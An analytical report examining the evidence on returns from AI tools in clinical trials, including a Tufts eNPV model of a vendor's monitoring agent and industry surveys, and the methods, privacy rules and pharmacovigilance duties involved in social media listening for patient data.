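Prasanna (2026), in *The Cost And ROI Of Agentic AI In Clinical Trials*, counts fewer labour hours and faster resolution of queries as "hard ROI". Including labour hours is too generous unless the company also says what happened to the hours saved. Prasanna is more convincing on costs, warning that vendors' proposals often emphasise the licence fee, while the sponsor may have to test the system again if the model or its instructions change. The $130,000 for testing and checking might therefore recur.

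The licence fee has become harder to predict. According to Newton's *What Will Life Science Orgs Do When The AI Bill Comes Through?*, OpenAI and Anthropic moved much of their business use in 2026 from a flat price per user to charges based on how much text a model reads and writes. AI agents can use far more text than a chatbot because they check their work and try again. Newton cites Uber, which had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by April. If heavy use raised the heart failure sponsor's licence bill from $200,000 to $450,000, the best case in the table would only break even.

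### Amendments, enrolment and queries

Upton told Proch that companies often look at operational measures as well as direct savings. Upton had seen examples presented at the Congress, which were faster protocol amendments, faster enrolment and fewer data queries. According to Schell, Bayer projected in a presentation there that AI could cut amendment cycle times by 30%, improve enrolment speed by 25% and reduce data queries by 60%. If Upton had Bayer's presentation in mind, the examples in the interview were forecasts rather than results.

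Avoiding an unnecessary amendment would save much more than writing it quickly. Amendments are common. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* reports that Britain's Health Research Authority reviewed 7,175 substantial amendments in 2021/22, compared with 2,674 new studies. It also cites American estimates from 2016 that implementing an amendment costs $141,000 to $535,000 on average. Shortening the amendment cycle by 30% wouldn't necessarily reduce that cost by 30%, since the sponsor would still need approval and have to introduce the change at every site.

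Faster enrolment is valuable mainly because the trial can finish sooner. At a 25% higher rate, enrolling the heart failure trial's 600 participants would take 12 months instead of 15. If Bayer meant 25% less time, it would take a little over 11 months, so a sponsor should check which definition a vendor uses.

Fewer queries save work for both the sponsor and the sites. At the $28 to $225 per query that Purri and colleagues cite, a 60% reduction from 5,000 queries would be worth between $84,000 and $675,000. Both figures assume that less work leads to lower spending and that the reduction doesn't come from the tool overlooking errors.

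### When can AI take the credit?

If amendments speed up after a company buys an AI tool, the tool may not be the cause, because reorganising the approval process can also save time. *Streamlining R&D permission for substantial amendments to oncology clinical trials* (I'Anson, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes how University College London Hospitals changed who arranged the sign-offs and cut the average time from receiving an amendment to approving it from about 41 days to 18. This 56% reduction is nearly twice what Bayer projected for AI.

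Even that result is less certain than it looks, because the new average may leave out the slowest amendments. The earlier average covered 113 amendments, the slowest of which took 130 days. The new one covered 26 amendments in a seven-week pilot, which was too short for an amendment that needed 130 days to be approved.

To credit AI with a change, a company needs to know what would have happened without it. Suppose amendments used to take 50 days. After the company introduces an AI tool, they take 35 days in trials that use it, a 30% reduction like Bayer's. But they also fall to 42 days in trials that don't use it, because the company has hired more regulatory staff. The AI then accounts for about 7 of the 15 days saved, assuming the two sets of trials would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

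That assumption fails if managers give the tool to their best teams or simplest trials. Random assignment avoids this problem, and a company that wants every team to have the tool eventually can randomise the order in which teams get it. The company should time the whole process, from the decision to change the protocol until the last site adopts the new version, because time saved in drafting an amendment may be lost waiting for a signature. The screening trial at Mass General Brigham shows that a randomised comparison is feasible for enrolment.

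A comparison group can also show benefits that a before-and-after figure would miss. A Bain survey found that the share of trials running at least 20% late had risen from 44% before 2020 to 54%. If a company's timelines stayed the same while other companies' timelines got longer, its AI tools may have helped.

Companies rarely publish such comparisons. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) reviewed industry claims of 40% to 97% time savings in regulatory writing and found that none had a control group measured over the same period. The companies reporting the savings had deployed or sold the tools. GSK claims a financial saving of about £8 million in late-stage asthma studies, but this too relies on a comparison with the company's own past process.

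Baser also points out that a large saving on one task can be a small saving overall, as with drafting study reports. Laura Matz, chief science and technology officer at Merck KGaA, similarly argues in BioWorld's *Pharma industry faces long haul to get return on investment from AI* that many companies get very little ROI because they haven't mapped the whole process to find where AI could make a difference.

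### What the Tufts studies count

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, an academic group led by Ken Getz, has tried to put a value on finishing trials earlier. It uses *expected net present value* (eNPV), which adds up a drug's future income and costs after allowing for the chance of failure and the delay before the money arrives:

eNPV = Σ *pₜ* × *Cₜ* / (1 + *d*)*ᵗ*

Here *Cₜ* is the net cash flow in year *t*, *pₜ* is the probability that the drug gets that far, and *d* is the annual discount rate. With a 20% chance of success and a discount rate of 10.5%, a profit of $100 million in ten years is worth about $7.4 million today. If the company earned it a year sooner, it would be worth $8.1 million.

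DiMasi, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Financial Value of Decentralized Clinical Trials*, applied this method to trials that use remote technology such as apps and sensors. The study wasn't about AI, but its ROI estimates varied widely with the time saved. They assumed that a drug's phase 2 trials would together finish three months sooner and that the technology would cost $1.9 million. The drug's eNPV rose by $8.75 million, an ROI of 4.62, or 462%. The ROI was 1.61 with one month saved and 9.25 with six.

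Each additional month saved added about $2.9 million, or nearly $670,000 a week, which is close to the value assumed for the heart failure trial. Extrapolating to zero months saved gives a gain of only about $0.2 million, or an ROI of roughly 0.1, so almost all of the return came from finishing sooner. The value of time also varies widely between drugs. In the sales data that DiMasi and colleagues used, peak annual sales had a mean of $1.85 billion but a median of $717 million, so a sponsor with an ordinary drug should use its own forecast.

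In August 2026 Tufts applied the method to an AI agent that helps monitors, the staff who check sites' records and conduct for the sponsor. The agent belongs to the software company Medable, whose staff also co-wrote the 2022 study. Medable's *New Tufts CSDD Analysis Finds AI Agents Can Deliver* (2026) gives these results for cancer drugs:

| | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in eNPV | $7.5 million | $21 million |
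| ROI | 64 times the cost | 82 times the cost |
| Lower spending on site visits, per trial | $4.4 million | $5.6 million |
| Value of other staff time saved | $0.6 million | $1.7 million |

Tufts left the last row out of the eNPV because the monitors could use that time on other studies, so it would be wrong to count every saved hour as cash. The model also allows for human checking. Pamela Tenaerts, Medable's chief medical officer, told PharmaVoice that monitors still check the agent's work, but it can automatically send a query about a missing value if the sponsor agrees.

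The inputs are much less convincing than the method. Medable, which sells the agent, supplied the figures for both its time savings and its cost. In the model, development finishes about 18 weeks sooner, mostly because enrolment takes 109 to 119 fewer days. It isn't obvious why an agent that helps trial monitors review data would shorten enrolment that much, and the announcement doesn't mention a control group. Lower spending on site visits is easier to believe, and could cover the cost of the agent even if enrolment didn't speed up.

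The very high ROI also depends on a low cost. If Tufts defined ROI as it did in 2022, a gain of $21 million and a ratio of 82 imply a cost of only about $256,000. With the same benefits, a cost of $1.1 million would reduce the ratio to about 18, which would still make it an excellent investment. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether the cost includes the sponsor's own spending on integration, testing and training.

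Tenaerts thinks the results would probably apply to other diseases to some degree, but told PharmaVoice that Medable hadn't modelled those diseases. Getz recommended that companies do their own modelling for their markets. Tufts and Medable planned to publish a peer-reviewed paper later in 2026, which should make the assumptions easier to check.

Companies in Getz's 2024 survey invested an average of $1.1 million in an AI-supported activity. At $75 an hour, a company would have to save nearly 14,700 staff hours to recover that sum, or about a year's work for eight people. Only 11% of the companies had fully implemented AI in their trials, and another 22% had partially implemented it.

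The average time reduction across the survey's examples of AI use was 18%, after counting the time spent on human review. This is far below most vendors' claims and probably a better starting point for a budget. But the figure averages companies' own estimates, and companies may have been more willing to report their successes. It is also not a return on investment, because the survey didn't compare the value of the time saved with the cost of each project.

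### What other surveys found

Surveys by industry groups and consultancies can show what returns companies expect and whether they measure them, but are weaker evidence of actual returns. The Alliance's April poll, Bain's survey and one by the consultancy Beghou all touched on returns. The Biotech Times covered Beghou's survey in December in *Beghou survey* (2026), an article that AI drafted from the company's announcement.

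| Survey | Who answered | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Pistoia Alliance, April | Audience at a conference of 300 people | 69% lacked clear metrics for AI's effect on the cost or time of research and development |
| Bain | 120 people at sponsors, CROs and sites | 65% of sponsors and CROs were piloting AI; 16% were redesigning roles and workflows around it |
| Beghou, December | 180 biopharma leaders | 94% expected a return within a year; 58% measured returns; 10% reported gains at scale |

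The April result casts some doubt on the "early signs" that many respondents reported in May. If most companies have no clear way to measure AI's effect on cost or time, many of these signs may be little more than impressions. But the two audiences were different, and the April question covered all drug research and development. The 22.7% who reported clear savings in May is also consistent with the April result, since 31% of the April respondents didn't say they lacked metrics.

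The April release also says that just 4% of respondents reported "tangible benefits of AI for R&D leadership". They probably chose R&D leadership when asked which teams benefit most. If so, the other 96% thought that another group had gained more, not that AI had brought no benefits.

If the Beghou survey's figures for expecting and measuring returns both cover all 180 leaders, at least 36% of them expected a return within a year but weren't measuring returns. The survey covered leaders of biopharma companies in general, so their answers may have been about sales or laboratory work as much as trials.

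Bain's respondents were more like the London audience. Most sponsors and CROs used AI in under a quarter of their studies, so an answer about a whole organisation's ROI may be based on only a few trials. The group that had redesigned its work and reported the greatest gains was also small, at most 19 people (16% of all 120 respondents).

The consultancy ZS found similar results to the poll's. About 30% of its respondents said they could demonstrate value in clinical work, and another 45% expected progress within a year. But ZS asked about investments in data, digital technology and AI together, so a company could have reported value that came from a new database rather than from AI.

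Expecting a return within a year may be realistic for a single tool but not for a whole company. *Cutting through the AI/ML Fog*, by Barakat, Giroux and colleagues, a group of consultants and Tufts researchers, cites a 2023 study of 255 companies, which took an average of six to seven years to fully implement recent innovations. The article recommends pilots of four to six weeks. In that time, the heart failure sponsor could find out whether the tool saves hours on data queries, but it would have to wait until the end of the trial, more than a year later, to learn whether those saved hours made the trial finish sooner.

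## Patient-generated data and social media listening

In the Pistoia Alliance poll, 37.5% of respondents said their organisation was actively using patient-generated data for clinical development decisions, beyond marketing. When asked about the main value of social media listening, 58.2% chose understanding patients' needs and experience, 12.2% chose informing trial design and endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), and 6.3% chose identifying side effects.

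The poll's answer options about the value of posts overlap. If a sponsor reads that people with heart failure mind sleeping badly more than walking slowly, and adds a sleep questionnaire to its trial, its staff could truthfully choose either understanding patients or informing endpoints. So the low vote for trial design doesn't mean that few respondents saw a use for posts in designing trials.

### What the 37.5% includes

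For the heart failure sponsor, the four kinds of patient-generated data that Upton listed might look like this:

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Digital health tool | A bathroom scale that sends in the patient's weight every day | Patients skip days |
| Patient-reported outcome | A questionnaire about breathlessness | It covers only what the sponsor thought to ask |
| Patient support programme | Notes from a nurse's calls to people taking the company's drug | It covers only people who enrol |
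| Social media | A forum post about sleeping upright in a chair | Nobody has checked the diagnosis |

Many trials already collect patient-reported outcomes, so the share of active social media listeners in the poll could be anywhere from zero to 37.5%. In the Upton and Proch interview, Proch asked whether any data showed how much of the industry uses social media listening, but Upton gave no figure.

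Companies that do monitor social media may not be doing it for trials. Aditya Tyagi, who manages the Alliance's social media project, said in an interview for *Social Media Is Replete With Patient RWD* (Proch, 2026) that medical affairs departments use a lot of the data for marketing, while some of it goes into drug development.

### From a question to a result

Cimiano, Brazda and colleagues (2026), in *Best practices for the collection and analysis of patient experience data*, demonstrate the process with a study of which other conditions patients with type 2 diabetes had, how severe these were and how they affected daily life. Posts suit such questions because the answers depend on patients' own experience, but they can't show whether a drug shrinks tumours. Posts can also reveal problems that a questionnaire's designers never considered.

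The researchers searched for online communities using terms such as "diabetes" and "HbA1c", a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. After reading a sample of posts from each, they chose 32 English-language forums, including Reddit and the site of the charity Diabetes UK. They downloaded whole forums rather than only the posts containing a keyword, so they could include posts such as "couldn't feel my feet again last night" and combine everything one person had written over two years.

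The posts went into a database that only a few administrators could open. Software then removed names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers before the posts moved to a second database for analysis. The team deleted the originals after 30 days, according to a poster by Cimiano, Brazda and colleagues (2026) in *POMELO*.

The researchers found that the most prolific accounts were automated, so to remove adverts they dropped every author with more than 5,000 posts in two years. That limit is nearly seven posts a day, so it would not have excluded an advertiser who posted five times a day. Duplicates are harder to remove. Software can delete identical posts, but a patient with accounts on two forums may count as two people, and matching the accounts is much harder once usernames are removed.

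Four algorithms then identified from the text whether the author was a patient, a caregiver or a health professional, whether the patient had type 2 diabetes, what HbA1c value they reported, and how severe their other conditions were. Two used handwritten rules or patterns, and the other two were trained on labelled examples. A large language model could do all four tasks from written instructions and would handle unusual wording better, although Cimiano and colleagues cite research in which models trained for a single task generally did better. They used a large language model only at the end, to summarise what patients had written about depression and daily life.

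The final dataset had 527,268 entries from 11,678 authors. Depression was by far the most common of the other conditions. About 1,290 authors reported it, and the software rated it highly severe for 459 of them.

People can check such results by reading a sample of the classified posts and asking patients whether the interpretation makes sense. The researchers tested two of the algorithms on posts they had held back, but the analysis itself used no human labelling. They also had not compared the findings with other evidence or discussed them with patient organisations.

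### Where the process fails

In those tests, the algorithm that identified people with diabetes was right 88% of the time, and the one that rated severity was right 77% of the time. The severity figure is less impressive than it looks. The software rated a post "medium" whenever it mentioned a condition without clear signs of high or low severity, so "medium" often meant "unknown". About 62% of the ratings in the published chart were "medium". If the test posts had a similar mix, a program that labelled every post "medium" would have been right about 62% of the time.

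The people who post may also differ from other patients. About 11% of those who posted reported depression, but the rate among all people with type 2 diabetes could be higher or lower. Some may have been depressed without mentioning it, and people who are struggling may be more likely to look for support online. Only a few dozen reported heart failure, a common complication of diabetes, perhaps because those patients discuss it elsewhere. A company that ranked conditions by the number of people posting about them would put heart failure near the bottom.

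The researchers accepted anyone who mentioned having type 2 diabetes or reported an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, and nobody verified the diagnoses. People with type 1 diabetes often have values that high too, and one of the paper's examples of how people state their gender comes from a woman who says she has type 1. The researchers also excluded people with a normal HbA1c, although someone whose treatment is working well can have one. That could make the remaining patients look sicker than average.

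Fake patients are becoming harder to detect. Tyagi told Proch that authenticating users is one of the biggest challenges, because a post could come from an AI agent. The limit of 5,000 posts wouldn't catch a supplement seller who used AI to run 50 accounts, each with ten believable posts. Cimiano and colleagues acknowledge that no ready-made tool removes this risk.

Software can also misread genuine posts. Some people call the diabetes drug Ozempic "Vitamin O", which an algorithm searching for the drug's name would miss. A simple keyword search would count someone who writes "no signs of retinopathy" as having this eye disease. Software could also easily classify a sarcastic post such as "Three nights without sleep, best drug ever" as praise. The overall accuracy figures don't show how often such mistakes occur.

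How much these errors matter depends on what the company wants to know. A few genuine posts about sleeping in a chair may justify asking about sleep in interviews, where a researcher can follow up. Estimating how many patients sleep in a chair is much harder, because each error can affect the count.

### The Alliance's framework and POMELO

The diabetes study illustrates a best-practice framework that the Alliance's social media group published in *Frontiers in Medicine* in January 2026. The group re-examined 63 studies from its earlier review, *Patient listening on social media for patient-focused drug development* (Cimiano, Collins and colleagues, 2024), and a panel of experts then discussed and agreed on each step of the framework. The experts, who also wrote the 2026 paper, work for Roche, Boehringer Ingelheim, Chiesi, the Alliance and Semalytix, a company that sells this kind of analysis.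 They know the practical problems well, but most of their employers would benefit if social media listening became more widely accepted.

The framework asks companies to:

- use several sources and explain how the choice might bias the results;
- follow each site's terms and document how they will limit harm to users;
- remove personal identifiers, and forbid analysts from searching online for patients' words;
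- remove adverts and fake accounts;
- set acceptable accuracy levels in advance and test the algorithms against them;
- compare the findings with other evidence.

It also recommends favouring precision over recall when there are plenty of posts, which means missing some relevant posts rather than including many irrelevant ones.

POMELO (Protocol for Social Media Listening Online) turns this advice into a 17-step questionnaire. Pistoia Alliance's *POMELO* describes it as covering study setup, data collection, the choice of algorithms and analysis. The questionnaire is also meant to help a company decide whether to use social media listening at all.

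The diabetes study, the published test of the framework so far, shows that a team can follow most of the steps, but not that following them produces the right answer. The study reports accuracy without stating what level the researchers had considered acceptable. The poster describes the results only as "ready" for comparison with other evidence. A more demanding test would have two teams use POMELO separately on the same question, then compare both sets of results with interviews.

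### Privacy, consent and platform terms

EU and UK data protection law gives health data special protection, so organisations can process it only under certain exceptions. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public". Cimiano and colleagues cite it, and argue that they could analyse posts that anyone could read without a password, without harming the people who wrote them.

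The exception applies to what people reveal about themselves, so it doesn't obviously cover a daughter's post about her father's heart failure, although the framework allows companies to use caregivers' posts. A company still needs a lawful basis for using the data and has to respect people's other rights, such as the right to object.

Data protection law may still apply to posts after usernames are removed. The posts are described as "pseudonymised" in the paper but "anonymised" in the poster, and the two terms mean different things. Pseudonymised data are generally still personal data, because someone with additional information could work out who the person is. With a public post, someone may be able to find that information using a search engine. This is why analysts following the framework must not search for quotes, and why the researchers paraphrased patients' words in their summary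 of depression.

Companies rarely ask the people who write the posts for consent. They would have to contact thousands of them individually, on forums that often don't let non-patients open accounts. According to the framework, people might also write differently if they knew researchers were reading. That is a reasonable scientific concern, but it also suggests that some people don't expect a drug company to read their posts.

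The paper cites British research guidance that accepts studies without consent if researchers don't undertake them "lightly or routinely" and the question is socially important and can't be answered in other ways. A single study of a rare disease might qualify, but a company that permanently monitors every mention of its brand would find it much harder to argue that it meets these conditions.

The framework does require ethics approval in some cases, such as research in closed groups or about under-18s, and studies that link several data sources. The diabetes researchers combined posts from 32 forums without approval, and the paper doesn't explain why this didn't count as linking sources.

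Platform terms are a separate obstacle. The researchers used sites whose terms didn't prohibit automated collection for non-commercial purposes, and obtained licences where necessary. A drug company's use of posts to develop a product may not count as non-commercial, so the company could need permission from many more sites. Tyagi told Proch that a post on Reddit becomes Reddit's property, but platforms usually take a broad licence rather than ownership. Even if Reddit owned the text, the author would still have data protection rights.

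*Pistoia Alliance Furthers Research on Using Social Media Listening in Drug Discovery* (Proffitt, 2026) describes the Alliance's survey of about 57 people with cancer, rare diseases or heart conditions in the US, Spain and Germany. A survey of 300 to 400 people is to follow. Tyagi said the early results were positive in all three countries, as long as companies used the data for altruistic purposes such as improving drugs. But the survey included only about six people for each combination of country and disease area. Patients who are happy to help develop better drugs may also feel differently about the use of their data in marketing, which Tyagi described as common.

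### When a post becomes a safety report

The Alliance's project leaves out pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects. But a company that finds a side effect mentioned in a social media post still has to deal with it, whatever the purpose of its study.

EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) is the main international standard for medicines already on the market. According to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), the guideline took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, and companies had until 18 September to adapt. The London audience therefore voted during the transition.

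Companies don't have to search other organisations' platforms for side effects, but if they monitor posts in a planned way, the guideline treats this as organised data collection. For a new project without a formal study protocol, the company has to document its aims, its sources, the data it will review, its method and how it will handle side effects. Regulators can ask to see this document.

A reportable case needs a side effect, a suspected medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. "Identifiable" means there is evidence of a real person, so the company doesn't need a name. A username alone isn't enough, but an age or sex is enough to identify a patient. A post saying "this stuff gives me headaches" from an unknown account wouldn't qualify, but "I'm 64 and ended up in hospital with a bleed after two weeks on this drug" probably would, if the drug was clear from the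 discussion.

A company normally has 15 days to report a side effect that is serious and unexpected. The 15 days start when someone reviewing the posts has enough information to recognise a reportable case, which may be weeks after the posts were downloaded. In planned listening, the company reports a case only if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the side effect. According to training material from ICH (2025), if an employee happens to see a side effect on Instagram, the company should instead handle it as a spontaneous report, which automatically implies a suspected link to the drug.

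Cimiano and colleagues say companies have no duty to report side effects that an algorithm detects in posts no person has read. The guideline doesn't state this exemption. It counts the time allowed for reporting from when the company "identifies" a side effect while reviewing the data, which software might arguably do. A company should check with its regulator before relying on the exemption. Having people read more posts would make a study more accurate, but the exemption would discourage this because the company could then have more side effects to report.

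### What posts have contributed to trials and drug safety

Social media posts have a documented role in the groundwork for choosing endpoints. Cimiano and colleagues cite a study that combined posts with published research to build a conceptual model of social anxiety disorder, meaning a map of its symptoms and their effects on daily life. Posts were particularly useful because people with this disorder can find it hard to talk to an interviewer they don't know. A sponsor could use the model to decide what to measure in a trial. Cimiano and colleagues say listening can support better endpoints, but they don't name any trial that changed its design or endpoints because of posts.

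Citeline's *EU Regulators Eye Social Media For Real-World Data Insights* reports that an EU panel drew up a seven-point plan for assessing the usefulness of social media data. But according to Proffitt, regulators don't yet accept findings from social media as part of real-world data. This matters less if a sponsor uses posts only to choose what to study. For example, if posts suggest that sleep matters to heart failure patients, the sponsor can confirm this in interviews and then measure sleep in a randomised trial. The regulator can then judge the drug on the trial's results.

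Wessel and Pogrebnyakov (2024), in *Using Social Media as a Source of Real-World Data*, note that most earlier research on social media concerned the safety of drugs already on the market. In slides for EU regulators, Torre (2024), in *EU Big Data Stakeholder Forum 2024*, lists possible benefits such as finding side effects earlier and identifying those people seldom report elsewhere.

The slides also mention WEB-RADR, a European research project that tested this idea. After discouraging results, the researchers advised against using Facebook and Twitter for broad statistical detection of new side effects, although they saw possible value in narrower areas such as drug abuse and drug use during pregnancy. Today's language models would interpret the posts more accurately, but they can't supply a dose or medical history that the patient left out.

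Rare side effects are particularly hard to detect from social media posts. Suppose a new drug causes liver damage in one in 1,000 people, and 2% of those affected post about it. Among 10,000 users, there would be about ten cases and most likely no posts. A million users would produce about 20 posts, but also about 1,000 cases, which doctors might already have reported.
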